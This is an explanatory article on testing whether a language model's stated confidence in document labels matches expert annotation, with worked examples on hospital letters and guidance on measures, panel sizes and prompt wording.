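# Calibrating a language model's stated confidence against expert annotation of ambiguous, incomplete and conflicting documents

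## What it means to check a model's confidence against experts

A large language model can read a document and extract a fact or assign a label, such as whether a scan report describes a narrowed artery or whether an insurance claim involves a serious injury. The model will sometimes be wrong, and rereading every document to find the errors would defeat the purpose of using it. An easier alternative is to ask the model how sure it is of each answer. The number or word it gives in response is called its verbalised confidence. This stated confidence may be useless, and checking it requires a record of which answers were right. For documents that take training to read, that record usually comes from expert annotation, the labels that people trained in the subject give to the same documents. The experts normally follow a codebook, a set of written rules for choosing labels.

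### A hospital letter in four versions

In an invented example of a clear case, a hospital writes to a family doctor about a 74-year-old woman who came in breathless, with swollen ankles. The letter includes a page from her echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, which shows the left side pumping far less blood than it should. The cardiologist's diagnosis is heart failure. The model receives the letter and the codebook, and is asked to label whether the patient has heart failure, "yes" or "no", and to give a confidence from 0 to 100 that the label is right. With only two labels, a confidence of 50 is equivalent to a coin toss. The model returns "yes" and 97. Five cardiologists, each working alone from the same letter and codebook, all record "yes".

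If the cardiologist had instead written "cannot exclude heart failure", the letter would be ambiguous, because its wording supports more than one label and competent readers may choose differently. If the letter left the diagnosis to the echocardiogram and that page were missing, the document would be incomplete. It would lack information on which the answer depends, since the symptoms fit heart failure but also fit other diseases. If the original letter were accompanied by one from a different clinic, whose author found a normal heart and attributed the breathlessness to lung disease, the documents would conflict. Each letter would be clear by itself, but the two would support incompatible labels. Ideally, the model's confidence would drop in all three cases, but it may well drop in one and not in another.

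Doctors do write like this, and their hedges are informative. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026) sorted 983 scan reports by their wording. They classed 152 as indeterminate because the radiologist had written "cannot be excluded", "possible", "equivocal" or similar. Of those 152 patients, 54 (35.5%) had appendicitis, compared with 0.8% where the wording was negative and 95.2% where it was positive. Two radiologists then reread the 152 reports, without looking at the images, to judge what the writer had meant. They agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Together they reclassified 33 reports as negative, including one that said "acute appendicitis cannot be excluded", and only one of those 33 patients had the disease. The other 119 reports stayed indeterminate.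 Trained readers can therefore sometimes tell what a hedging writer thought, but often the writer had no firm opinion.

The confidence a phrase conveys depends on who reads it. In the survey behind *Interpretive differences between patients and radiologists regarding the diagnostic confidence* (2017), both groups gave "cannot exclude cancer" the lowest likelihood of the phrases offered, but radiologists ranked "diagnostic for metastatic disease" highest, while patients ranked it third. Even among radiologists, a phrase has no exact percentage, so researchers whose method MIT News described in April 2025 represent each phrase as a range of probabilities, some likelier than others.

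Missing information is at least as common. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, checked whether 584 published case reports documented enough facts to place the patient in a risk category on one of five standard clinical calculators. The facts were sufficient in 52% of the reports, and in only 13% for the calculator that doctors use for chest pain. A yes/no codebook gives annotators no way to record that information is missing. Vera Zúñiga's extraction scheme has three labels for each finding, "present", "absent" and "unknown". With an "unknown" label, the cardiologists would not have to guess about the letter with the missing page.

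### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the absolute confidence values.

A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose two models each label 100 letters, and each matches the experts on 70. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 70%. Its calibration is perfect, so its confidence is useful for estimating how many errors a batch contains. But it has no discrimination, because its 30 mistakes have the same confidence as its correct answers. Model B gives 99% to each of its 70 right answers and 95% to each of its 30 wrong ones. Its discrimination is perfect, so anyone who sends the answers marked 95% to a cardiologist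 will catch every mistake. But its calibration is terrible, because its average confidence is about 98% and it is right only 70% of the time.

Model A is more realistic than it looks. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, point out that a system which guesses at random between two options, and always states 50%, gets a perfect score on the most common measure of calibration. The two properties also seem to be only weakly related in real models. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, measured both in 80 models on exam-style questions and found that the correlation between them was generally low, and close to zero when the researchers inferred confidence from hedging words such as "probably".

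*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) is a fair example of a simple check against experts. On insurance files, it reports over 95% agreement with expert assessment where the model's confidence was above 0.85, and about 85% where it was between 0.70 and 0.85. Agreement rose with confidence, and the model was, if anything, underconfident in the middle band. Scores below 0.70 were used to flag files for manual review. That is sensible practice, but judging calibration in this range would require the agreement rate, and this is where the ambiguous files should be.

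Older models did worse in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which tested them on radiology reports. Grok rated 69% of its answers 10 out of 10, and GPT-4o mini rated 84% of its answers 9. The correlation between a model's self-rating and its accuracy never exceeded 0.124.

An average can also hide errors that point in opposite directions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. One of their tests asked for a guess at a person's age at death, within a margin that the researchers varied. The models were overconfident at the narrowest margin, where they stated 34% and had less than a 10% chance of being right, but underconfident at the widest, where they stated 80% and had a 92% chance. If the same held for hospital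 letters, a set of mostly clear letters could make a model look tolerably calibrated even if its stated confidence on the hard ones was far too high.

### What a stated 70% could mean

Say the model answers "no" for the letter that says "cannot exclude heart failure" and gives a confidence of 70. This could mean there is a 70% chance that "no" matches the experts' label, which is usually the majority label, the one most of the annotators chose. It could also mean that 70% of experts would record "no", which is a claim about the annotator distribution, the share of experts who chose, or would choose, each label. Or it could mean there is a 70% chance that the patient does not have heart failure.

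On the clear letter, all of these are near 100, but on the hedged letter they differ. Suppose ten cardiologists read it, and seven record "no" while three take the phrase as a guarded yes. The majority label is "no", and a model that could foresee the split should be nearly certain, say 98%, of matching it. The share of experts who agree is 70%. If hedged letters about hearts behaved like the hedged reports about appendicitis, "no" would be true of the patient roughly 65% of the time. So 98, 70 and 65 could all be correct confidences for the same label on the same letter. Researchers should settle which of them the expert labels can test before the experts start, especially if the experts are likely to split.

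When a model uses a letter to answer a question about a patient, common prompt wording doesn't specify whether its confidence should be that the answer is true of the letter or true of the patient. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), for example, includes this note in its prompts: "The confidence indicates how likely you think your answer is true."

The difference is large in practice. In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) had a model read coronary CT reports and record how narrow each heart artery was on a six-step scale. Radiologists who annotated the same text chose the same step for 967 of 1,077 arteries. The researchers also compared the CT findings with invasive angiography, a more reliable test that patients had within 90 days. The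 CT findings and angiography disagreed on whether an artery was seriously obstructed for 476 of 1,641 arteries. (A model extracted the angiography results too, so some of those disagreements may be its own errors.) Both comparisons were available for 138 arteries. The CT findings disagreed with angiography for 42 of these, and the model had read the CT report correctly for 38 of the 42. The two reports conflict like the letters in the example, except that the model had only one of them to go on.

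The model's best uncertainty signal was token probability, the probability it assigns internally to the words it outputs. Adding this to what the researchers already knew about the artery raised their score for detecting extraction errors from 0.805 to 0.862, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for detecting disagreements with angiography barely rose, from 0.618 to 0.625. Verbalised confidence added little to either. A team that tested token probability only against angiography might have dismissed it, even though it helped catch misread reports.

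Even if we set aside the medical facts and compare a model only with experts, "agreeing with the experts" can mean several things. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of models that grade medical text, cites a model whose verdicts agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time. If that model had stated 80% confidence on every item, its confidence would look about right measured against agreement with at least one expert, but 29 points too high measured against agreement with the majority.

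The model and the experts also have to judge the same statement. *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) compared the model's confidence that a factor was a "modifiable gap" with experts' agreement on a related but different point. The two sets of scores tended to rise together, with rank correlations of 0.38 and 0.36, but the paper rightly calls the comparison exploratory and not a test of calibration.

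### Early work

The practice of asking for a number goes back to May 2022, when Lin, Hilton and Evans, in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on arithmetic problems until it could follow an answer with "61%" or "medium". They distinguished this "verbalized probability" from token probability, which may be low for each phrasing of a claim that can be phrased in many ways, even if the claim is certain. Two months later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) showed that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, but it used internal probabilities rather than stated numbers. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that the confidence ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated was typically better calibrated than their own answer probabilities, often with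 half the error. Xiong and colleagues reported less encouraging results: stated values mostly fell between 80 and 100, in multiples of five, well above the models' accuracy, and every method performed poorly on questions that needed professional knowledge. These early findings come from models that have since been superseded, tested on trivia, arithmetic, code and exam questions with an answer key. Kadavath and colleagues could easily define a correct answer as accepted truth "according to humans" because the truth and the human consensus nearly always coincide on a trivia question, but the two may differ on a hedged hospital letter.

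### The order of work

1. Write the question and the codebook, including what to record when a document does not settle the matter. Give the experts and the model the same rules.
2. Decide what the expert labels stand for: the majority label, the annotator distribution, or a fact that someone established later by other means.
3. Collect documents, with enough ambiguous, incomplete and conflicting ones to analyse each kind separately. Have several experts label each document without seeing one another's answers or the model's.
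4. Ask the model for a label and a confidence on the same documents, and word the request so that the confidence refers to whatever the expert labels stand for.
5. Measure calibration and discrimination, for which there are standard formulas, first on the whole sample and then on each kind of difficult document.
6. If the numbers are off, fit a recalibration, a correction that maps stated confidence to a better-founded number without changing the model. Fit it on some of the labelled documents and test it on the others; Vera Zúñiga set aside 30% of cases for the fitting. Those who can train the model may try that as well.
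7. Choose the confidence above which to accept the model's label, and send everything below it to the experts. Keep drawing a few accepted documents for them too, since confident mistakes will not turn up any other way.

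## Deciding what the expert labels stand for

If ten cardiologists split seven to three over the hedged letter, researchers still need a rule for marking the model right or wrong. They can use a single expert's label, use the majority label, have the experts discuss the letter until they agree, or keep the annotator distribution.

### Four possible targets

With one expert per document, "correct" means that the model chose the same label as that person. This is good enough when the answer is a fact on record, such as an admission date, because any careful reader would copy the same thing. Having a second reader label a sample of the documents will show how often the first makes mistakes. One expert is not enough for the hedged letter, because the model's score would depend on which cardiologist read it. If no second expert is available, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*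 (2025) recommends recruiting less qualified annotators and testing whether they or the model better match the expert. This provides a baseline for the model, but it doesn't show where another expert would have disagreed.

With the majority label, "correct" means that the model's answer matches that of most of the panel. This works well when there is one right answer and experts occasionally make unrelated mistakes, because the others can outvote whoever is wrong. It also suits an organisation that decides by vote. But a 3 to 2 vote produces the same label as a 5 to 0 vote.

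A label agreed after discussion suits a legal rule, or any codebook meant to settle every case. Suppose an insurer counts an injury as serious if the claimant spent more than three nights in hospital. If two adjusters disagree about a file, one of them has probably miscounted or overlooked a transfer between hospitals, and a short conversation will show which. The model's answer is then correct if it matches the one the experts reach after pointing out each other's oversights. The risk is that people defer to a confident colleague. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, warn that panel members influence each other in ways that can help or harm. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes a panel that used a facilitator for this reason, and cites evidence that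 a majority vote after individual assessment is about as accurate as forced consensus.

The annotator distribution is the right target for a contested reading, where experts who know the rules and have read carefully still differ. The model's confidence in a label is then correct if it equals the share of experts who would choose that label, even though the label itself is neither correct nor incorrect. Such disagreement can be extensive. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), 80 raters judged the same 50 items and their agreement was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance, so a majority label would discard most of the information in their judgments.

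Medical researchers use all of these approaches. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, by Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, reviewed 318 studies that relied on expert panels. The experts judged independently in 33% of the studies and discussed every case in 27%. In 11% they judged independently and then discussed the cases on which they differed, and in 8% an extra expert broke ties. The method was unclear in the rest. For a calibration test, independent judgement followed by discussion is the safest design, provided researchers save the first round of votes. They need those votes to calculate a majority label or a vote share, and can't recover them from an agreed label.

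### Why exact vote shares look miscalibrated

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) tests vote shares against the majority label, using ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 crowd workers judged each of several thousand pairs of sentences. The workers decided whether the first sentence makes the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. The dataset's creators chose pairs that had divided earlier annotators, and some divided the new ones too. Given "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom", 35 workers judged "The woman is sewing" definitely correct, 34 definitely incorrect and 31 neither.

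The argument has four steps:

1. Imagine a classifier that knows the votes and reports the exact shares. For a pair that splits 60/30/10, it gives the three labels 60%, 30% and 10%. As a description of how people label the pair, this is perfect.
2. The classifier's answer is the label with the largest share. That is the majority label by definition, so its accuracy is 100%.
3. Its confidence in that answer is the share itself, which is below 100% wherever anyone dissented.
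4. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Accuracy is 100% in every group, so the ECE is 100% minus the average confidence.

On the part of ChaosNLI that Baan, Aziz and colleagues tested, a classifier that reproduced the annotators' votes exactly had an ECE of 0.25, which means that the majority label had 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they had trained for the task, matched the majority on only 74% of the pairs but had an ECE of 0.14, so by the usual measure it was the better calibrated of the two. The experiment used RoBERTa's internal probabilities, but the same arithmetic applies to verbalised confidence.

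The paper concludes that confidence should not be calibrated against the majority label when people disagree. This follows if confidence means the share of people who chose an answer. If it means the chance of matching the majority, the imaginary classifier really is underconfident, because it states 60% for answers that always match.

If the label is the panel's majority vote, the right confidence depends on the size of the panel. If 60% of all cardiologists would record "no", a random panel of five will have a "no" majority 68% of the time, and a random panel of 100 about 97% of the time. A model given the 60% figure but not the votes should therefore state 68% confidence in a "no" majority for the panel of five and 97% for the panel of 100.

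Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) address this ambiguity in a follow-up paper, *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*. They point out that when a model spreads its probability evenly over the labels, it may mean that people would find every label plausible or that the model's answer is not to be trusted. They recommend against using one set of probabilities to represent both. They also note that where annotators must follow one prescribed reading, as with the insurer's rule, there is by definition no variation in the labels to predict, so confidence can be about error alone.

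### Measures that use the vote shares

Baan, Aziz and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model with the distribution of annotators' labels. Here, m(c) is the probability the model gives to label c on a document, and e(c) is the share of experts who chose that label.

**Entropy error** compares how undecided the model is with how divided the experts are:

H(m) − H(e), where H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

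H is entropy, which is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. A negative error means the model's probabilities are more concentrated than the experts' labels.

**Ranking score** is the share of documents on which the model and the experts put all the labels in the same order:

(documents where m and e rank the labels identically) ÷ (all documents)

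**Distribution error** is the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares:

½ Σ |m(c) − e(c)|

It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap.

For the letter on which seven experts record "no" and three record "yes", a model that answers "no" with 98% confidence ranks the labels correctly, but its entropy error is 0.14 − 0.88 = −0.74 and its distribution error is 0.28. If it answers "yes" with 70% confidence, its entropy error is 0 because its stated probabilities have the same entropy as the experts' labels, but it ranks the labels in the wrong order and its distribution error is 0.40. Entropy error should therefore never be the only measure. With two labels, the ranking score is the same as accuracy against the majority, and a single stated confidence is enough to calculate all three measures. With three or more labels, the model has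 to state a number for each.

These measures can reveal problems that ECE misses. The researchers applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that softens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by one common factor, to RoBERTa. ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distribution error only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made fewer very large errors, but it also matched the votes almost exactly on fewer pairs. The typical entropy error went from −0.26 to +0.12, which means the model's probabilities went from too concentrated to too spread out.

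The researchers estimated how low the distribution error could realistically go by drawing 20 of the 100 votes on each pair and using each label's share of those 20 as a prediction. The resulting errors were far smaller than RoBERTa's, with or without the correction. The comparison slightly favors the human sample because its 20 votes are also counted in the 100.

### A worked example

Suppose five experts label each of 100 documents. They are unanimous on 60 and split 3 to 2 on the other 40. Three models always choose the majority label but state different levels of confidence. The first states the vote share, which is 100% on the unanimous documents and 60% on the split ones. The second always states 100%, and the third always states 84%.

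Scoring against the majority label leaves no gap between the first model's confidence and its accuracy on the 60 unanimous documents. On the 40 split documents, the model states 60% confidence and is always right, a gap of 0.40. Its ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16.

Now suppose "correct" means matching an expert drawn at random from the five, as in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026). On the split documents, the first model states 60% confidence and would match the drawn expert 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0. The second model states 100% confidence on all documents but would match on 84% of them (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 60%), so its ECE is 0.16.

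| Stated confidence | ECE, majority label | ECE, random expert | Average distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share (100% or 60%) | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 100% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Always 84% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.19 |

The ranking of the first two models reverses when the target changes. The third has the same ECE as the first under both definitions, although its confidence doesn't distinguish the documents that divide the experts from the rest, and only the distribution error shows this. A team that wants low confidence to flag contested documents should therefore report a per-document measure alongside ECE.

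Researchers can replace the usual 1 or 0 for each answer with the share of experts who agree with it, which is simpler than drawing experts at random. They face the same choice of target when they fit a correction. Tao, Luo and colleagues show that a correction fitted to majority labels can worsen the match with individual experts.

### How many experts

A vote share from a small panel is a rough estimate. If a share p of all suitable experts would choose a label, the share in a random panel of n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.8 and five experts, that is about 0.18, so observed shares of 60% and 100% would both be common. The standard error falls to 0.13 with 10 experts, 0.09 with 20 and 0.04 with 100. Even a unanimous vote doesn't establish that all experts would agree, because a panel of five will be unanimous about a third of the time on a document where one expert in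 five would dissent.

This noise gives even a perfect model a nonzero error. On documents with two possible labels, where 80% of experts would choose one of them, a model that stated exactly 80% would have an average distribution error of 0.13 against panels of five. Researchers should calculate this floor before judging a model by how far its error is from zero. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) compares its models with such a floor.

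The number of experts needed depends on how their labels will be used. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained classifiers on votes from 3 to 100 ChaosNLI annotators per item. Ten annotators gave 91% of the achievable improvement in matching the vote shares, but only 74% of the improvement in identifying which items people disagree about. The latter figure rose to 89% with 20 annotators and 98% with 50. These results are for training, but a test depends directly on the quality of the votes. Kohli found that the entropy of three votes correlates at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, rising to 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with 20. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measured how polarised annotators are, also found little benefit beyond 20 per item.

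Most expert panels are much smaller than that. The median in the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed was three. Three experts can provide a majority label, but not a usable vote share for a single document. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends at least three because two offer no consensus when they differ. Small panels may also make models look worse than they are. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, found only weak correlations between human and model uncertainty, but with three to five annotators per text, even a perfect model's correlation would have been well below 1.

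ECE doesn't require an accurate share of "yes" votes for every document. If a model states 60% on 40 documents and five experts label each, there are 200 votes to compare with that 60%. If the votes are independent, the standard error of their average is about 0.035. But if the same five people label every document and one of them says "yes" to every hint of disease, the result reflects those five people's judgment more than that of cardiologists in general.

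If experts can provide 1,000 readings, five readings on each of 200 documents are better for estimating ECE, while 20 on each of 50 documents are better for testing whether the model can identify contested documents. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also notes that the best split between more items and more labels depends on the aim. A reasonable compromise is to collect five readings on most documents and 20 on a random subset.

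### Real disagreement or carelessness

Careless annotation can look like disagreement. If each expert mislabels 5% of clear letters, a panel of five will have at least one dissenter on 23% of them. A model that rightly states 99% confidence on those letters would seem overconfident.

Mixing in clear documents with known answers gives an estimate of how often each expert makes careless mistakes. Experts can also relabel some documents a few weeks later, without seeing their first answers. If two experts each repeat their own label and still differ, the disagreement is probably real. If an expert's label changes, the cause may be carelessness or a document that this expert finds borderline, and asking which sentence decided the label will often show which. Comparing experts also requires them to label enough of the same documents, and *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA*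 (2025) describes software that distributes documents with this in mind.

Some disagreement between annotators comes from unclear guidelines and disappears once someone clarifies a rule, so it isn't a real dispute about what the document means. Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2026), in *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, had a junior doctor and a geriatrician label falls, delirium, dementia and nine other conditions in hospital letters. The two first labelled 50 documents separately, discussed every difference, and added clarifications and examples to the guidelines. Their agreement on detailed labels for whole documents (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.71 in that pilot to 0.79 on the 409 test documents that both labelled later, though practice and the different set of letters may account for part of the increase.

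Statistical models can estimate how reliable each annotator is. The best-known, by Dawid and Skene, assumes that every item has a single true label and treats departures from it as error. That assumption is reasonable for the insurer's rule, but Kohli warns that applying it to contested readings destroys the information a vote share is supposed to preserve. Baan, Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard even to define an annotation error when several answers are plausible.

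Researchers should record who the annotators are, because an average can mislead when groups of annotators disagree. If five cardiologists all record "no" and five family doctors all record "yes", the 50% share of "yes" labels describes neither group.

### Experts' own confidence

A vote share doesn't show how sure the voters were. Five cardiologists may all record "no" for the letter with the missing echocardiogram, even though each thinks "no" is only slightly more likely than "yes". A model that states 60% confidence in "no" then looks badly underconfident against the 5 to 0 vote, although 60% is close to the experts' own confidence. On another letter, they may split 3 to 2 with each of them certain. The first letter needs more information and the second needs a clearer rule, but from the votes alone, only the second would seem difficult.

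Recording experts' confidence takes little effort, yet only 16 of the 318 studies in the review by Kellerhuis and colleagues did so. Their methods included ratings from 1 to 10, percentages and categories such as "likely present". Some used the ratings to exclude patients the experts were very unsure about. Doing the same in a calibration test would remove the documents of most interest.

Guellil and colleagues offer a simple scheme to copy. Their annotators can mark a label "Low confidence" when the document contains too little information, or when it describes something unusual that its writer attributes to the condition. One example is a patient with delirium who saw children running around the house, since the guidelines regard hallucinations as rare in delirium. A separate mark, "Suspected", records that the writer was unsure. An annotator can use "Suspected" without "Low confidence",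 for example when certain that the phrase "cannot exclude heart failure" expresses a suspicion.

Experts' confidence ratings are more useful for sorting documents than as a target for the model's stated confidence. Nobody has checked that a cardiologist who writes 80% is right 80% of the time, and one expert may write 80% where another who is equally sure writes 60%. Having experts mark low confidence and give a reason is enough to separate thin evidence from contested wording when analyzing the results.

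### When the experts share a mistake

All of these targets treat the experts as the standard, but the experts may share the same error. Suppose that all five cardiologists learned the same outdated threshold for heart failure. A model that applies the current threshold with 95% confidence will be marked wrong and overconfident, while a model that repeats the experts' mistake will score well. Recruiting 20 more cardiologists with the same training would only make the wrong answer seem more certain.

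This arguably matters less for some claims than for others. If the confidence is about how experts would apply a codebook to a letter, the experts' shared reading is very nearly the correct answer by definition. That argument is reasonable when the claim is about the meaning of a contested phrase, but not when users will take the number as the chance that the patient is ill.

The best way to verify claims about the patient is to check at least a sample of them against outside evidence. Of the 81 panel studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, ten compared the panel's diagnosis with another method, such as clinical follow-up or a definitive test on some of the patients. The experts can also use later information when they choose the labels. In *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a cardiologist, a neurologist and an internist reviewed the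 unclear cases of fainting using long-term follow-up, and met to discuss those they could not agree on. Such labels are better evidence about the patient but a poor test of how well the model reads the documents, because the model never saw the later information.

If the labels can't be checked against an outside source, new experts can review the documents on which a confident model contradicted a unanimous panel, without knowing which answer came from the model. They should also review some documents on which the model and the panel agreed. Otherwise, corrections can only favour the model, and mistakes it shares with the panel will go uncorrected.

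The model also shouldn't be the source of the shared mistake. In 18% of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed, the experts could see the result of the test they were helping to evaluate. Bertens and colleagues warn that this can make a test look more accurate than it is. An expert who has just read the model's answer, "heart failure, 97%", is no longer an independent check on that confidence.

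## Asking the model for its confidence

When a model answers "no, 70", it produces the 70 the same way as the "no". It writes one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) at a time, picking each according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. This process doesn't force the 70 to match the probability the model assigned to "no". A model could learn from its training text that people often write "95% sure", and write 95 after every answer. Recent experiments suggest that the number usually has some basis in the answer, but that it partly measures something other than the chance of being right.

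### Where the number comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, while it rated its confidence in its own answers to trivia questions. They copied the activity at the line break just after one answer to the same place after another. Activity from a low-confidence answer lowered the stated confidence in a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Blocking the model's access to the question and answer while it wrote the number made almost no difference. The model apparently evaluates an answer as soon as it has written it, and reports the result later if the prompt asks for a confidence. Six measures based on token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, so this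 evaluation is more than a copy of token probability.

A model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to give an answer more than the answer's correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model then decided whether to show its answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well confidence predicted correctness using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The same calculation, comparing shown answers with withheld ones, measured how well confidence predicted the decision. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

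Stated confidence would predict the model's decision somewhat better than it predicts correctness even if it were purely an estimate of correctness, provided the model based its decision on that estimate. So for the four models that answered without reasoning first, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

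Studies of smaller models have found similar results. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), replacing a wrong answer with the right one shifted the model's confidence about as much as replacing it with another plausible wrong one. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traced stated confidence to training examples. It compared examples that resembled the question and answer with examples that only contained similar expressions of confidence. Larger models did not rely more than smaller ones on the examples that resembled the question and answer.

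### Numbers or words

A model can also express confidence by hedging ("probably not"), but measuring calibration then requires converting the hedges to numbers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used human ratings of hedged sentences to train a small model to do this. Its typical error was about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 14 for GPT-5.

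Whether numbers or verbal hedges work better depends heavily on the model. On a set of short factual questions, GPT-5's numbers had an AUROC of 0.72 and its hedges only 0.53, even though the prompt told it to hedge when unsure. The result was reversed for Claude Sonnet 4, with 0.49 for numbers and 0.82 for hedges. Without the instruction to hedge, most models' hedges were close to useless.

Hedges also change meaning between tasks. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) measured how consistently 13 models repeated a claim when they attached a given hedge to it. For GPT-5, the value of a hedge learned from one set of questions was off by 0.11 on similar questions and by 0.26 on a different task, so a table of hedge values built on trivia should not be trusted on hospital letters. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues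 (2025) improved the match between hedges and consistency by up to 61% by prompting models to reflect on their uncertainty. But a model can be consistently wrong, so this doesn't show that the hedges predicted accuracy any better.

A fixed list of phrases avoids the conversion. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). When Kumaran compared such a list with a 0–100 scale, neither was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The phrases helped with Gemma 4 31B, which wrote 100 for more than 98% of its answers to one set of exam questions but varied its phrases. Numbers are still the simpler choice for a test against experts, because a phrase that covers 90% to 100% is too coarse for documents on which nearly all the experts agree.

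### The scale

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that a scale from 0 to 20 gave higher metacognitive efficiency than 0 to 100 for all seven models they tried. An efficiency of 1 means that confidence captures all the available information about which answers are right. Efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One possible reason is that each step on a 0–20 scale is worth five percentage points, and models mostly write multiples of five anyway.

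Unusual scales work poorly. When the lowest permitted value was 60, the models' answers clustered even more tightly near the top. When the range was 3 to 38, one model wrote a number well outside it in 21% of its replies. The advantage of 0–20 is small and was measured on exam, arithmetic and common-misconception questions, so a team should try both scales on a few dozen labelled documents before adopting 0–20.

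### Before or after the answer

The model should state its confidence after it gives the label. In Gemma, the internal state that determines stated confidence forms once the answer is complete, and when Kumaran and colleagues intervened at the position just before the answer, the stated confidence did not change. A confidence number written first can reflect how hard the letter looks, but the model has not yet chosen the label it is supposed to rate.

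Asking for the model's confidence in a second request, rather than in the same reply as its answer, seems to make little difference. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five small open models their own answers back to rate, and the average stated confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any test.

Letting a model reason before it chooses a label may improve its calibration. GPT-5's numerical confidence and verbal hedges were both better calibrated when Tao, Yeh and colleagues let it reason at moderate length than when they kept its reasoning to a minimum. But the models in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* had to write a rationale before each answer, and their confidence was still nearly uninformative.

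### One figure or one for every label

Asking for a probability for every label provides the numbers needed to calculate distribution error and makes the model consider the alternatives. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé tested a limited version of this on four text-labelling tasks with Qwen3-32B. They asked for the two most likely labels with a probability for each, and used only the higher probability as the confidence. AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.689, and ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.202. These gains are modest, and an ECE of 0.2 is still poor, but the extra request uses only a few more tokens.

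### Naming the event

The prompt also has to tell the model which target its confidence refers to. For the hospital letter, a prompt aimed at the share of experts could read:

> Use the codebook to label whether this letter records heart failure: "yes", "no" or "unknown". Judge what is written in the letter, not what is likely to be true of the patient. Cardiologists are labelling the same letter with the same codebook, each working alone. After choosing your label, estimate how many out of 100 such cardiologists would choose each label. The three numbers must add up to 100. Reply with JSON only, in this order: label, yes, no, unknown.

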